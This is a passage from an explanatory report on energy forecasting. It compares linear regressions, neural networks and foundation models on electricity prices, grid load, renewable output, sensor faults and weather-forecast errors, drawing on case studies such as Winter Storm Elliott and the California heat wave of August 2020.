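Every model became less accurate during the crisis. The averaged hybrid's MAE quadrupled, but it was still 18 percent lower than that of the DNN, the best benchmark, and its RMSE was 23 percent lower. Before the crisis, the hybrid's MAE had been only 9 percent lower than the DNN's.

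However, the hybrid's MAE rose proportionally as much as LEAR's. Both increased by a factor of about 4.1, compared with 4.5 for the DNN and 4.6 for the GAM. The DNN was 17 percent more accurate than LEAR before the crisis and 9 percent more accurate during it, but 4 percent less accurate afterwards.

It's hard to say how much of the hybrid's lead comes from the network inside it. El Mahtout and Ziel also tested a purely linear version with the same style of updating, on data from January 2023 to January 2025. Its MAE was 13.86 euros, slightly below the benchmark DNN's 13.95 and well below LEAR's 16.16. Adding the hidden layer reduced the error by about 11 percent, to 12.39. The crisis period is more relevant here, but that test has no such linear version, so we can't separate the effect of the network from that of the updating.

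The benchmarks were also at a disadvantage in the crisis test. El Mahtout and Ziel cut the training windows of LEAR and the DNN to one year because the earlier test period left less history. LEAR also ran without its usual short windows. In early 2023, a model with a one-year window was still trained mostly on the extreme prices of 2022, which may explain why LEAR and the DNN recovered so slowly.

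Their experiments with updating suggest that models can forget too fast as well as too slowly. When they updated the single hybrid each day on only the latest day's data, its MAE in the later test was 27 euros, more than twice the 12.39 it reached with the tuned window. Training from scratch every day gave 12.78, so continuing from the previous day's weights reduced the MAE by only 3 percent, but it cut the computing time for the two-year test from 278 to 39 seconds.

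### Linear forecasts in the war years

In a second study of German prices, the linear models did better. In *Learning the Probability Distributions of Day-Ahead Electricity Prices*, Hanus and Baruník (2025) compared linear models with two neural networks in forecasting the whole price distribution from mid-2019 to the end of 2023. The linear forecasts come from four LEAR models and, as in Marcjasz and colleagues' study, a quantile regression on the latest 182 days. The QRM version of the regression uses the average of the four LEAR forecasts, and the QRA version uses each separately. One network is the Johnson's SU network from Marcjasz and colleagues' study. The other is a new design that estimates the probability that the price stays below each of 31 thresholds. The table gives the CRPS.

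| Period | LEAR with QRM | LEAR with QRA | New network, four runs averaged | Average of the two networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2019 to 2020 | 1.352 | 1.649 | 1.374 | 1.320 |
| 2021 | 4.189 | 4.933 | 5.551 | 4.776 |
| 2022 | 10.651 | 12.035 | 13.475 | 13.100 |
| 2023 | 4.422 | 5.359 | 5.240 | 5.200 |

In the calm first period, the average of the two networks beats the better linear forecast by 2 percent. In the three periods from 2021 onward, the linear forecast beats the network average by 12, 19 and 15 percent. Hanus and Baruník conclude that methods which need large training sets adapt too slowly to sudden changes, and that networks do better when the distribution of prices is fairly stable.

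The new network has a weakness in a rising market because its thresholds are quantiles of past prices. If the highest threshold is 200 euros, the network can learn how likely the price is to pass 200, but its training target is the same whether the price reaches 210 or 600. The tree ensemble in the temperature example has a similar limit. Hanus and Baruník suggest that thresholds from past data may be one reason why their forecasts lagged behind rising prices in June 2022.

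The size of the linear forecast's lead should be treated with some caution because it depends on the software. When Hanus and Baruník ran the QRM method with an older implementation of LEAR, its CRPS for the first period was 1.662 instead of 1.352. This 19 percent gap between two programs for the same method is as large as the widest gap between the linear forecast and the networks. The 2022 result is the most robust, since both linear versions beat the networks that year. In 2023 the QRA version fell slightly behind the networks.

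In the crisis, LEAR did worse than the networks in one German study (El Mahtout and Ziel) and better in the other (Hanus and Baruník). The studies use different measures, but differences in how well LEAR could adapt may also explain the results. El Mahtout and Ziel trained LEAR on a single year of prices. Hanus and Baruník's version could use the last eight and twelve weeks, plus a quantile regression on the last half-year, while the networks it beat were trained on about four years of history. In both studies, the winning model could put more weight on recent prices than its rivals did. Neither study varied updating speed and model type separately in the crisis, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

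Singapore, which relies on imported gas, had a break at the same time. Cai, Li and Wang (2025), in *Electricity Market Predictability*, compared 15 models there and found that September 2021 was the most common break date across their inputs. Two kinds of gradient-boosted trees and a generalized linear model predicted prices best, ahead of feed-forward networks with up to five hidden layers. The trees had an advantage that they lack in the temperature example, because Cai and colleagues forecast relative changes in price, and a price can reach a record without a record change.

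### Winter Storm Elliott

The largest errors in operators' demand forecasts come from extreme weather. For example, PJM's early forecast of peak demand during Winter Storm Elliott was off by 14 percent. Yet weather forecasts had pointed to severe cold on 23 and 24 December as early as 14 December, according to *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards.

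Several features of the storm would have made load hard to forecast for any model trained on past winters. It arrived on a holiday weekend, and models have few or no past examples of extreme cold at Christmas. A GAM without a term for the combination would add the usual effect of cold to the usual effect of a holiday. That sum would be too low if families heat their homes all day while offices also stay heated to keep their pipes from freezing. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) points out that high winds on the coldest days increase heating demand. A model with temperature as its only weather input would miss this increase.

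Electricity use for heating also doesn't rise in a straight line as temperatures fall. A heat pump that delivers three units of heat per unit of electricity in mild weather may deliver only two in a hard frost, and many systems then switch to backup heaters that deliver one. To get 30 kilowatt-hours of heat, a household would use 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity in mild weather, 15 in a hard frost and 30 on backup heat. Where many homes have such systems, load rises fastest at the low temperatures that are rarest in the training data. A regression that extends a straight line from ordinary winter days will forecast too low, and a tree ensemble will forecast even lower.

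Electricity use had also exceeded forecasts in some areas during cold spells before Elliott, according to FERC staff findings reported by Utility Dive. The American Public Power Association reported that the inquiry's early observations listed load forecasting among the needs that earlier inquiries had raised. Better forecasts alone would not have prevented the emergency, because FERC and NERC found that, at the worst point, 90,500 MW of power plants in the eastern United States were unexpectedly out of action or running below capacity.

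These errors come from the forecasts operators were using. They show how large a miss can get, but we can't tell whether a neural network or a regression would have done better without a second model's forecasts for the same hours.

### The California heat wave of August 2020

A heat wave led to rotating blackouts in California on 14 and 15 August 2020. The state's main grid operator, CAISO, had forecast peak demand well for both days. The table uses figures from Energy-Storage.news' *California power outage report says generation-plus-storage crucial to prevent it happening again*.

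| August 2020 | Day-ahead forecast of peak (MW) | Actual peak (MW) | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 46,257 | 46,797 | −1.2% |
| 15 | 45,514 | 44,947 | +1.3% |
| 16 | 44,395 | 43,815 | +1.3% |
| 17 | 49,825 | 45,152 | +10.3% |

Other forecasts were less accurate. According to CAISO's *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis*, the companies that buy power for customers scheduled 3,386 MW less than the actual peak on the 14th and 3,434 MW less on the 15th, more than 7 percent too low. CAISO has a second step that should compare such schedules with its own forecast and line up more plants. An earlier software change kept that step from detecting the gap, so CAISO's more accurate forecast did not have its intended effect.

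In the early evening of the 14th, when demand not met by wind and solar was highest, solar plants also produced about 1,570 MW less than they had offered the day before, and wind farms about 410 MW less. Their combined shortfall was more than three times the 540 MW by which CAISO had underestimated the day's peak demand.

The longer-term forecast was also too low, but by design. California's rules required suppliers to secure enough capacity for a peak that demand was expected to exceed in half of all years, plus a margin of 15 percent. FERC's *California Heat Events Inquiry Presentation* (2020) puts that peak at 44.7 gigawatts for August 2020, or 51.4 gigawatts with the margin. On August 14, demand of 46.8 gigawatts and plant outages of 5.4 gigawatts added up to 52.2 gigawatts. Even an accurate average-year forecast can leave a grid short in what the head of the state's utility regulator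 called a once-in-35-year event.

The forecast for 17 August has by far the largest error in the table, yet it may have been the most useful. After the governor declared an emergency on the 16th, the state organised a wide effort to avoid the shortages that CAISO projected for the following days. Demand on the 17th was 4,673 MW below the forecast. Some of that difference was probably ordinary error, but some must have come from people and businesses cutting their use because of the warning.

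Training data that includes such days will pair extreme heat with a peak of only 45,152 MW, and the next model may wrongly learn that load levels off in a heat wave. The recorded load for 14 August is also too low, because it leaves out what customers would have used if they hadn't lost power or been paid by utilities to use less. CAISO estimated that the utilities' programmes delivered up to about 80 percent of their credited 1,482 MW, or nearly 1,200 MW, that evening. To estimate what people would have used, a forecaster has to add both amounts back before training. The correction matters most for flexible models such as neural networks and tree ensembles, which can closely fit a few unusual days.

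## What happens when the input data are faulty?

Faulty inputs generally worsen forecasts from any model, and published tests don't show that linear models are consistently more robust than neural networks. In a 2026 benchmark of simulated sensor faults, the model with the lowest error on clean data no longer had the lowest error under faults on both energy datasets. Averaging several networks was the only remedy that lowered errors on every dataset with and without faults, and the reductions were small. Errors in weather forecasts can greatly worsen forecasts of solar output and heat demand, but recent studies have measured this effect mainly for foundation models.

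### From a bad reading to a bad forecast

Readings go missing when a communication link fails. A meter can get stuck and repeat its last value for hours, or drift from the true value as it ages. Timestamps can shift, so that the 7 a.m. load is recorded at 6 a.m. Weather forecasts can be late or wrong, and someone may alter the data on purpose. Unlike a lockdown or a storm, these faults do not change how much energy people consume or turbines produce.

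In a linear model, an error in an input moves the forecast in proportion to that input's coefficient. Suppose the model gives a weight of 0.6 to yesterday's load at the same hour, and that reading was 200 MW too high. The forecast is then 120 MW too high, regardless of the weather. A seasonal naive forecast that repeats the previous week's load would be 200 MW too high a week later. A temperature regression that doesn't use past load would be unaffected until someone refitted it on the bad data.

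A network's response can depend on its other inputs. Take a tiny network with one hidden node, where $y$ is yesterday's load in megawatts and $T$ is today's temperature:

$$\hat y = 600 + 0.4\,y + 0.5\max(0,\;y+50T-2{,}300).$$

The true value of $y$ is 1,000, but the meter recorded 1,200. At 18 degrees the node outputs zero with either value, so the forecast is 80 MW too high. At 32 degrees the node is active and adds another 100 MW, for a total error of 180 MW. At 24 degrees the bad reading switches the node on, and the error is 130 MW. An engineer can read the 0.6 off the linear model, but the practical way to learn how a network with thousands of nodes responds is to feed it bad values under many conditions.

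### Eight simulated faults

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) tests how seven forecasting models handle sensor faults. Its benchmark, SensorFault-Bench, has four datasets: air quality in Beijing, traffic on Californian freeways, a turbine at the Penmanshiel wind farm, and ETTh1, which contains hourly readings from electrical transformers. Every model receives the last 96 hours of data. For the turbine, the data include 65 measurements, and the models predict its power over the next six hours. For the transformers, they predict all seven series over the next 96 hours.

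| Fault | Effect on the history | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Moves readings away from their true level | 0.75 standard deviations |
| Attenuation | Shrinks the ups and downs | A quarter of their size |
| Noise | Adds random errors | Standard deviation of 1 |
| Spike | Changes one reading per series | 7.5 standard deviations |
| Time stretch | Slows down half of the history | Factor of 5 |
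| Time compression | Speeds up half of the history, then repeats the last value | A tenth of its length |
| Stuck sensor | Freezes the reading | The whole history |
| Missing data | Removes all series at once | Half of the history |

Apart from missing data, each fault affects at most half of the series. For each test the team draws a severity at random between harmless and the strongest setting, and it leaves the values to be predicted unchanged. The degradation score for fault $p$ is

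$$D_p=\frac{\text{mean squared error under fault } p}{\text{mean squared error on clean data}},$$

and a model's overall score is the largest of its eight $D_p$. A score of 1 means that no fault increased the error, and a score of 2 that the worst fault doubled it.

The table gives mean squared errors on standardised data, and lower values are better. The naive forecast repeats the last value for the turbine data and the previous day's values for the transformer data. ModernTCN is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters along the whole history.

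| Model | Turbine: clean | Turbine: worst fault | Turbine: score | Transformers: clean | Transformers: worst fault | Transformers: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.389 | 0.514 | 1.320 | 0.634 | 0.817 | 1.288 |
| DLinear | 0.340 | 0.428 | 1.259 | 0.438 | 0.548 | 1.251 |
| GRU | 0.346 | 0.368 | 1.064 | 0.664 | 0.707 | 1.064 |
| ModernTCN | 0.336 | 0.397 | 1.183 | 0.462 | 0.562 | 1.216 |
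| TSMixer | 0.353 | 0.443 | 1.256 | 0.475 | 0.555 | 1.169 |
| PatchTST | 0.354 | 0.426 | 1.202 | 0.431 | 0.566 | 1.312 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.401 | 0.466 | 1.160 | 0.496 | 0.718 | 1.448 |

On the turbine, ModernTCN has the lowest error on clean data. The GRU's error is 3 percent higher, but under its worst fault it is 7 percent lower than ModernTCN's, so the GRU is the better choice for an operator with unreliable sensors. On the transformers, PatchTST leads on clean data, but DLinear leads by about 3 percent under faults. DLinear, the only fitted linear model in the test, shows no general advantage in robustness, since its score is better than PatchTST's on the transformers but worse on the turbine.

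A low degradation score isn't enough to recommend a model, because a model that ignored its inputs and always forecast the long-run average would score a perfect 1. On the transformer data, the GRU has the best score of all the models, 1.064, but its error on clean data is higher than that of simply repeating the previous day.

On the turbine data without faults, Chronos-2 has a higher error than a forecast that repeats the last value, although faults add relatively little to that error. On the transformers, its score is the worst of the seven. A stuck sensor raised the squared error by 45 percent, or about 20 percent in RMSE, whereas the worst of the drift, attenuation, noise and spike faults raised the squared error by only 15 percent. Windmann and colleagues suggest that a model not trained on the task has to judge from the history alone whether a flat line means a broken sensor or a steady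 process. They did not test this explanation.

The result also depends on what the models have to predict. When they predicted only the electrical transformers' oil temperature, six hours ahead, the scores of all seven models rose to between 5.6 and 7.5, and Chronos-2 had the second-best score. Oil temperature is very easy to predict over six hours, so the error on clean data, which is the score's denominator, is tiny. For PatchTST, the worst fault added 0.094 to the squared error for oil temperature and 0.084 to the average for all seven series at the same horizon, but the scores were 6.2 and 1.3. The scores are therefore useful for comparing models on the same task, but not for comparing a model's results across tasks.

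Retuning and retraining a network can also change its robustness. When the team repeated the tuning and training with three seeds, the leading models stayed the same, but TSMixer's score on the turbine ranged from 1.13 to 1.47, while its clean error stayed between 0.351 and 0.359. PatchTST's score on the Beijing data was about 1.4 with two seeds and 3.5 with the third, with almost the same clean error. For that third seed, 14 PatchTST configurations had nearly equal validation errors, but four had an average score of 2.4 and the other ten an average of 1.3. A forecaster who chooses between such configurations on clean validation data can't see this difference.

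The benchmark simulates faults one at a time, while a failing data link might cause gaps, late readings and wrong timestamps together. Windmann and colleagues chose the strongest fault settings for comparability and didn't estimate them from fault records. They also left out ARIMA, GAMs and regression with weather forecasts, so the results provide little evidence about the models a utility would be replacing.

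### Why Chronos-2 did better in FETS

Different inputs may explain the poor result on clean turbine data, given that Chronos-2 with covariates had the lowest median error in the FETS benchmark. FETS supplied weather forecasts, which accounted for much of the model's lead in wind and solar power, while SensorFault-Bench supplied only past measurements.

FETS also gave Chronos-2 much longer histories than Windmann and colleagues, who supplied 96 past values. For forecasts of 96 steps, usually one day, Obermeier and colleagues report that the median error fell from 0.461 with 672 past values to 0.416 with 2,000. The six-hour horizon that Windmann and colleagues used for the turbine also helps the naive forecast, because the most recent reading is still a useful guide. FETS mostly tested forecasts one to three days ahead and included no naive forecast.

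The two studies also compared Chronos-2 with different models. SensorFault-Bench used models trained on about 21 months of data from the same turbine, with up to 40 settings tried for each. FETS used tree ensembles tuned on a short stretch of data. The scoring may also have mattered, since mean squared error gives the worst misses much more weight than a median over many experiments does. A company could reasonably use Chronos-2 for day-ahead wind forecasts with good weather data and still prefer a small trained network for the next six hours.

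### Training models to tolerate faults

Windmann and colleagues tested seven remedies on the models they had trained. The table shows how five of the remedies changed the squared error under the worst fault, averaged over the models. Without any remedy, this average was about 0.41 for the turbine data and 0.59 for the transformer data.

| Remedy | Turbine | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging several trained copies | −0.016 | −0.007 |
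| Adversarial training | −0.026 | −0.005 |
| Training with random noise | −0.016 | +0.008 |
| Training on other simulated faults | −0.008 | +0.002 |
| Subtracting the recent average | +0.037 | +0.010 |

Adversarial training means training on inputs altered in the direction that most increases the model's error. It gave the largest improvement on the turbine, about 6 percent, and lowered the error under faults on all four datasets, but it slightly raised the error on clean Beijing data. Averaging lowered the error on both clean and faulty inputs for all four datasets, though it can't remove an error that a bad reading causes in every copy.

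Training on simulated faults helped on the traffic data, but on the turbine data its effect on the degradation score changed sign from one seed to another. The test was demanding because the test faults differed from the training faults. A utility that knows how its own meters tend to fail could train on those faults and might gain more.

The last remedy resembles the step PatchTST already uses to handle unfamiliar load levels. It lowered the transformers' error on clean data by 0.045 but raised their error on faulty data. A method that helps with real changes in demand can therefore increase the harm from false ones, perhaps because a stuck or drifting sensor distorts the average.

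### Missing readings at eight wind farms

A direct comparison of a regression and a network comes from Stratigakos and Andrianesis (2025), in *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting*. They forecast the output of a 100 MW wind farm in New York State from the last three 15-minute readings at eight neighbouring farms, including its own, and a weather-based production forecast. The network is a feed-forward one with four hidden layers. With complete data, the normalised RMSE in percent was:

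| Model | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 3.51 | 9.91 | 15.51 | 23.83 |
| Linear regression | 2.58 | 7.97 | 12.12 | 16.73 |
| Network | 2.76 | 8.29 | 11.69 | 14.74 |

Readings were then removed at random during the test. In the harshest setting, a farm that was sending data had a 20 percent chance of dropping out at the next step, and a farm that had dropped out had a 90 percent chance of staying out. Gaps lasted two and a half hours on average, and each farm's data were missing $0.2/(0.2+0.1)$, or two-thirds, of the time.

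The industry's usual fix is to fill a gap with the last value received. This worked best when gaps lasted a single step, with errors close to those for complete data. With longer gaps it became much less accurate, and training the model for missing data worked better. That training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the error $L$ in the worst case,

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\alpha}\;L(\theta,\alpha),$$

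where $\alpha$ marks which readings are missing. A single set of weights tends to be too cautious, because it relies on the weather-based forecast and almost ignores the readings even when they arrive. A separate model for each case is impossible, since 24 readings can be missing in $2^{24}$, or nearly 17 million, combinations. Stratigakos and Andrianesis therefore use an algorithm that picks out the few cases that matter most and learns separate weights for those. For forecasts 15 minutes ahead, it first separates the cases where the farm's own latest reading is present from those where it is missing.

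In the harshest setting, forecasting 15 minutes ahead, the linear model with one set of weights had an error of 16.1 percent, even with a correction for each missing reading. With twenty sets, the error was 7.5 percent, still almost three times the error with complete data. Missing readings did less harm at longer horizons, where the weather-based forecast provides more of the information.

When both models had this training, the linear model usually had the lower error up to an hour ahead, and the network had the lower error at two and four hours. The order was the same with complete data, so neither type of model was especially vulnerable to gaps. The treatment of the gaps mattered more than the choice of model. However, the experiment removed readings at random, and a storm that cuts communications at all eight farms could be harder to handle.

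### Wrong weather forecasts

A model that responds correctly to temperature will also respond to an error in the temperature forecast, whether it is a GAM or a transformer. The size of the resulting error depends partly on which weather data the model learned from. Suppose that in the city where each degree of heat adds 40 MW, actual temperatures vary with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, and forecasts add an independent error with a standard deviation of 2. A regression trained on observed temperatures learns the true 40 MW per degree. In use, it receives forecasts, and its typical error is $40\times2=80$ MW. A regression trained on archived forecasts learns a smaller coefficient,

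$$40\times\frac{4^2}{4^2+2^2}=32 \text{ MW per degree},$$

and its typical error is about 72 MW. Many published experiments use observed weather for both training and testing, which hides this problem and makes models that depend on weather look better than they would in use.

Obermeier and colleagues measured part of the effect by running Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 once with near-ideal weather data for the forecast period and once with the weather forecasts an operator would have had. The values are median NRMSE.

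| Series | Chronos-2, near-ideal | Chronos-2, real forecast | TiRex-2, near-ideal | TiRex-2, real forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German load | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.041 |
| German onshore wind | 0.255 | 0.258 | 0.237 | 0.250 |
| German offshore wind | 0.464 | 0.501 | 0.423 | 0.445 |
| German solar | 0.227 | 0.264 | 0.209 | 0.239 |
| Heat demand in Flensburg | 0.110 | 0.128 | 0.107 | 0.123 |
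| Power line, Baltic Eagle | 0.602 | 0.972 | 0.619 | 1.024 |

Real forecasts did not change the error for German load, probably because forecast errors in different regions partly cancel and recent load already contains much of the information. They raised the error by about 15 percent for solar output and heat demand, and by more than 60 percent for the power line, which shares its name with an offshore wind farm. Both models were affected similarly, but the comparison included neither a regression nor a tree ensemble.

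In *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting*, Spoek, Ben Hicham and colleagues (2026) tested two foundation models on district heating in Munich and Flensburg. Over a full year, both models beat all the trained baselines, which included ARIMA, boosted trees and several neural networks. On the main dataset, Chronos-2's RMSE was 12.5 percent of average demand. But the main comparison assumes that the next day's temperature is known exactly, and such an error could easily grow by a sixth with real temperature forecasts. *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting* (2026) likewise uses observed weather to compare 11 models on a university building, and varies the weather source for only one of them, the foundation model TimesFM.

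Faulty temperature data may matter little on small local grids. *Short Term Load Forecasts of Low Voltage Demand* (2018) found that adding temperature, whether observed or forecast, barely changed accuracy. Temperature forecasts lowered the error on only 7 of 100 feeders, the lines that carry power to local customers.

Forecasters can sometimes correct a poor weather forecast before a load model uses it. In the competition that de Vilmarest and Goude won, the supplied temperature forecasts were off by 3.0 degrees on average. Reusing the latest available temperature from the same hour, one or two days old, would have cut the average error to 2.1 degrees. The winners cut it to 1.7 degrees with a linear regression on the supplied forecast, its recent errors and that earlier temperature. For the city in the example, a 1.3-degree reduction in error corresponds to 52 MW of load on a hot day. The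 correction helps any model that uses temperature, so a utility should try it before concluding that the load model is at fault.

### Deliberate tampering

Tampering differs from an ordinary fault because someone may choose the changes that do the most damage. False records that overstate demand can lead an operator to buy power nobody needs, and records that understate it can leave the grid short of power. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, reports that widely used load forecasting models stop giving reliable forecasts under large-scale tampering. Classical models are also vulnerable, and *A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) describes significant errors in a standard linear load regression fitted to corrupted records.

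The usual defence is to find and remove suspicious values before forecasting. This works for both regressions and networks, but real events can look suspicious too. A strict filter might have removed the first days of the French lockdown, even though the models needed those data.

Robust regression, the defence tested in the 2025 paper, limits how far a few bad records can pull the fitted model, much as using a median instead of a mean limits the effect of outliers. If four readings are 1,000 MW and a faulty fifth is 2,000 MW, the mean is 1,200 MW but the median is still 1,000 MW. The protection weakens as the share of false records grows, and if three of the five readings are false, the median can be false too.

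For networks, *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) uses adversarial training, which adds contaminated inputs to the training data. A network trained this way resists the kinds of tampering included in its training data, but an attacker can try another kind. Neither defence shows whether a regression or a network is easier to protect, because that would require testing both on the same altered records.

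## What do grid operators use, and what do regulators ask of them?

Electric utilities have forecast demand with neural networks since the 1990s, alongside regressions and other classical models. Official forecasts in Europe tend to be more accurate than repeating the previous day's values, but outsiders can predict and correct part of their error. Regulators have begun to ask utilities where they use AI. Neither New York's order of September 2026 nor the EU's AI Act specifies which kind of forecasting model a grid operator should use.

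### Neural forecasters of the 1990s

One of the most widely used early systems was ANNSTLF, the Artificial Neural Network Short-Term Load Forecaster. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for American utilities, sponsored it. In an early report, EPRI counted twenty utilities that had installed the system, several of which ran it in live operation. By 1998 the number had grown to 35 in the United States and Canada (Khotanzad, Afkhami-Rohani and Maratukulam, *ANNSTLF*, 1998).

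The 1998 version contained two networks. One predicted tomorrow's load, and the other predicted the change from today's load. The system combined the two forecasts with weights that it kept adjusting. Suppose load at 6 p.m. today is 4,000 MW. If the first network predicts 4,300 MW for 6 p.m. tomorrow and the second predicts a rise of 200 MW, to 4,200 MW, weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give a combined forecast of 4,240 MW. Bansal compared the same two targets, level and change, in 2026 and found that they suit different horizons.

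Much of the system dealt with weather and holidays. It adjusted temperature linearly for humidity and wind, so a windy winter day could count as a colder one. For a holiday, it estimated the peak first and then reshaped the day's curve to fit it. EPRI's report also describes a separate network that turned the next day's forecast high and low into 24 hourly temperatures. An earlier version of the system changed its networks' parameters during use in response to their latest errors, so forecasters were updating networks in operation long before the pandemic made the practice look urgent.

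Vendors soon built neural networks into control-room software. *Neural network based short-term electric load forecasting* describes a program from the engineering company ABB that ran inside a utility's energy management system, the software operators use to watch and control the grid. The program forecast hourly load for the current day and up to seven days ahead. In *Short Term Energy Forecasting with Neural Networks*, McMenamin and Monforte (1998) explained neural networks to economists as flexible nonlinear equations that can be fitted by nonlinear least squares.

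Most networks of that period were feed-forward. Their long use shows that utilities can run a neural forecaster, but it doesn't help much in judging an LSTM or a transformer.

### The doubts of 2001

Many forecasting experts doubted the reported successes of neural networks. To explain why, Hippert, Pedreira and Souza (2001), in *Neural networks for short-term load forecasting*, examined how researchers had designed and tested the networks in 40 papers published in leading electrical engineering journals between 1991 and 1999. The main weaknesses they found were that most of the networks seemed too large for their data and that most of the researchers had not tested them systematically.

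A simple count shows how quickly a network could outgrow its data. Take one with 60 inputs, 50 hidden nodes and 24 outputs. Each hidden node has 60 weights and a constant, and each output has 50 weights and a constant, so the total is

$$50\times 61 + 24\times 51 = 4{,}274.$$

A year of training data contains 365 days, or 8,760 hourly values. That is about two values per weight, but neighbouring hours are so alike that the number of independent values per weight is lower. A predecessor of the two-network system of 1998 had 38 networks, and the system that followed that predecessor had 24, one for each hour of the day.

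Some researchers also trained their networks until the training error fell to a chosen level. That rule can't detect overfitting, because the training error keeps falling while a network memorises noise. Only one of the papers reported that linear models did better than its networks. Networks may really have done better nearly every time, but researchers also seldom publish a new method that did worse than existing ones.

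ANNSTLF was an industrial success, and Khotanzad and colleagues tested its third generation on data from ten utilities, a broad sample for the time. They compared it with the previous version, so the test can show that the system improved but not how much a utility would have lost by keeping a good regression.

Hippert and colleagues also wrote that linear regressions remained popular partly because engineers and operators could attach a physical meaning to their parts. *Large neural networks for electricity load forecasting* (2005) returned to the size problem and compared several methods, because very large networks had apparently succeeded in practice despite it. The later tests on London households suggest that the number of weights is at best a rough guide to whether a network will overfit.

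### What operators run today

Outsiders know little about the forecasting methods grid operators use now. Kazmi and Tao (2022), in *How good are TSO load and renewable generation forecasts*, studied forecasts by Europe's transmission system operators (TSOs), the companies that run the high-voltage grids. They found no public documentation of the operators' methods or of when those methods changed. The most useful evidence on replacement would be an operator's published forecast errors before and after it switched to a neural network, but outsiders can't make that comparison if the operator doesn't disclose the date of the switch.

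The known systems differ in how much they leave to people. EDF in France relies mainly on GAMs, and its experts corrected the forecasts by hand during the first lockdown. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, publishes week-ahead hourly demand forecasts from several models side by side and marks the one in use. Its operators can therefore switch models without waiting for retraining.

Deep learning is also in use. The editor's introduction to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists load and weather forecasting among utilities' current uses of AI. Britain's system operator was using AI to predict renewable generation by 2020, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA, 2020). The operator has since worked with the non-profit Open Climate Fix on solar forecasts that combine satellite images of cloud with weather forecasts. Solar output is a natural place to start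 because moving clouds are hard to describe with the few inputs a regression usually takes.

### Santee Cooper and Google

In September 2026, Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, announced that it is adopting WeatherNext 2, Google's AI weather model, to improve the inputs to its load forecasts. According to Google Cloud (2026), the model can produce hundreds of possible weather scenarios in under a minute and forecast up to 15 days ahead. A better temperature forecast helps any load model that uses it, so the project is not evidence that a neural network should replace the regression that predicts load from temperature.

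The utility's chief financial officer, Tami Wilson, gave unusually concrete figures for the cost of an error. Utility Dive reported Wilson's estimate that one degree of difference in the temperature can change demand by about 100 MW, and that replacing that power in an emergency can cost up to \$100,000 an hour. That works out at

$$\frac{\$100{,}000}{100\text{ MWh}} = \$1{,}000 \text{ per MWh},$$

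close to the price of emergency power that Hong and Lee give for California.

Wilson expects savings of millions of dollars a year. At the top price, the new forecast would have to remove a full degree of error for a total of ten hours to save one million dollars. A mild winter may not have ten such hours, so much of the saving would have to come from smaller improvements on ordinary days. The release includes no figures for forecast error before or after the change.

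Raiford Smith of Google Cloud said that physics-based weather forecasts do well for 24 to 48 hours but then become significantly less accurate. Smith is selling the alternative, and physical models remain useful for well over two days. But if Smith is right about the first 48 hours, the new model has the least to add to day-ahead scheduling. It could help more with decisions utilities make several days ahead, such as buying fuel or delaying maintenance before a cold spell.

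AI weather models have drawbacks for energy forecasting too. Rohwer (2025), in *Recent Advancements in Wind, Solar and (Load) Forecasting*, a presentation from a German forecasting company, notes that they often lack the variables that energy forecasts need and tend to smooth the weather. Smoothing matters a great deal for wind power, which rises with roughly the cube of wind speed until the turbine reaches full output. If the wind blows at 6 metres per second for half the day and 12 for the other half, average output is proportional to

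$$\frac{6^3+12^3}{2}=972.$$

A smoothed forecast of 9 metres per second all day gives $9^3=729$, which is 25 percent too low, even though the average wind speed is right. Rohwer's company sells forecasts based on physical weather models and sees machine learning as a way to improve them.

Google is also helping Santee Cooper build a custom forecasting model that accounts for local conditions, including two artificial lakes large enough to create their own microclimate. Wilson said accountability and risk management would stay with human operators. The utility did not immediately tell Utility Dive what the tools cost or exactly which processes it would automate.

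### How good official forecasts are

Kazmi and Tao compared day-ahead forecasts with outcomes in 16 European countries, using load data from 2015 to 2021 and wind and solar data from 2017 to 2021. One of their measures is the relative error

$$\text{rMAE}=\frac{\text{MAE of the official forecast}}{\text{MAE of repeating the previous day}}.$$

A value below 1 means the official forecast is more accurate than the baseline. Most forecasts scored below 1, but Kazmi and Tao saw considerable room for improvement in most of them.

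For load, the baseline is fairly easy to beat because it uses Sunday's demand to forecast Monday's. Using demand from the same day last week avoids that mistake. Kazmi and Tao point out that the baseline also has an unfair advantage, because operators sometimes prepare their forecasts 36 to 40 hours ahead and may not yet have all of the previous day's data that the baseline uses.

Errors in forecasts of renewable output nearly doubled over five years, but they grew roughly in proportion to generation, so the increase doesn't mean that forecasters got worse. A typical error of 10 percent is 500 MW when a country's wind farms produce 5,000 MW, and 1,000 MW when they produce 10,000 MW. The operator then has to find twice as much power to cover the error, so the same percentage error becomes more expensive as wind and solar grow.

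Kazmi and Tao also found that errors were highly autocorrelated, meaning that a forecast that was too low at one time was likely to be too low soon afterwards. An ideal forecast would leave no such pattern. Suppose that the latest error known when the forecast is made has a correlation of $\rho$ with the error about to occur. Adding $\rho$ times the known error to the new forecast reduces the typical error to

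$$\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

of its former size. With a correlation of 0.6, a forecaster who was 500 MW too low yesterday would add 300 MW today, and the typical error would fall by 20 percent.

The gain from correcting for autocorrelated errors depends on how long the correlation lasts. If errors follow an autoregression with an hourly correlation of 0.9 and have no daily pattern, the correlation after 24 hours is only $0.9^{24}\approx0.08$, and correcting for it would lower the typical error by 0.3 percent. Even when hourly autocorrelation is high, correcting for it may therefore improve day-ahead forecasts very little.

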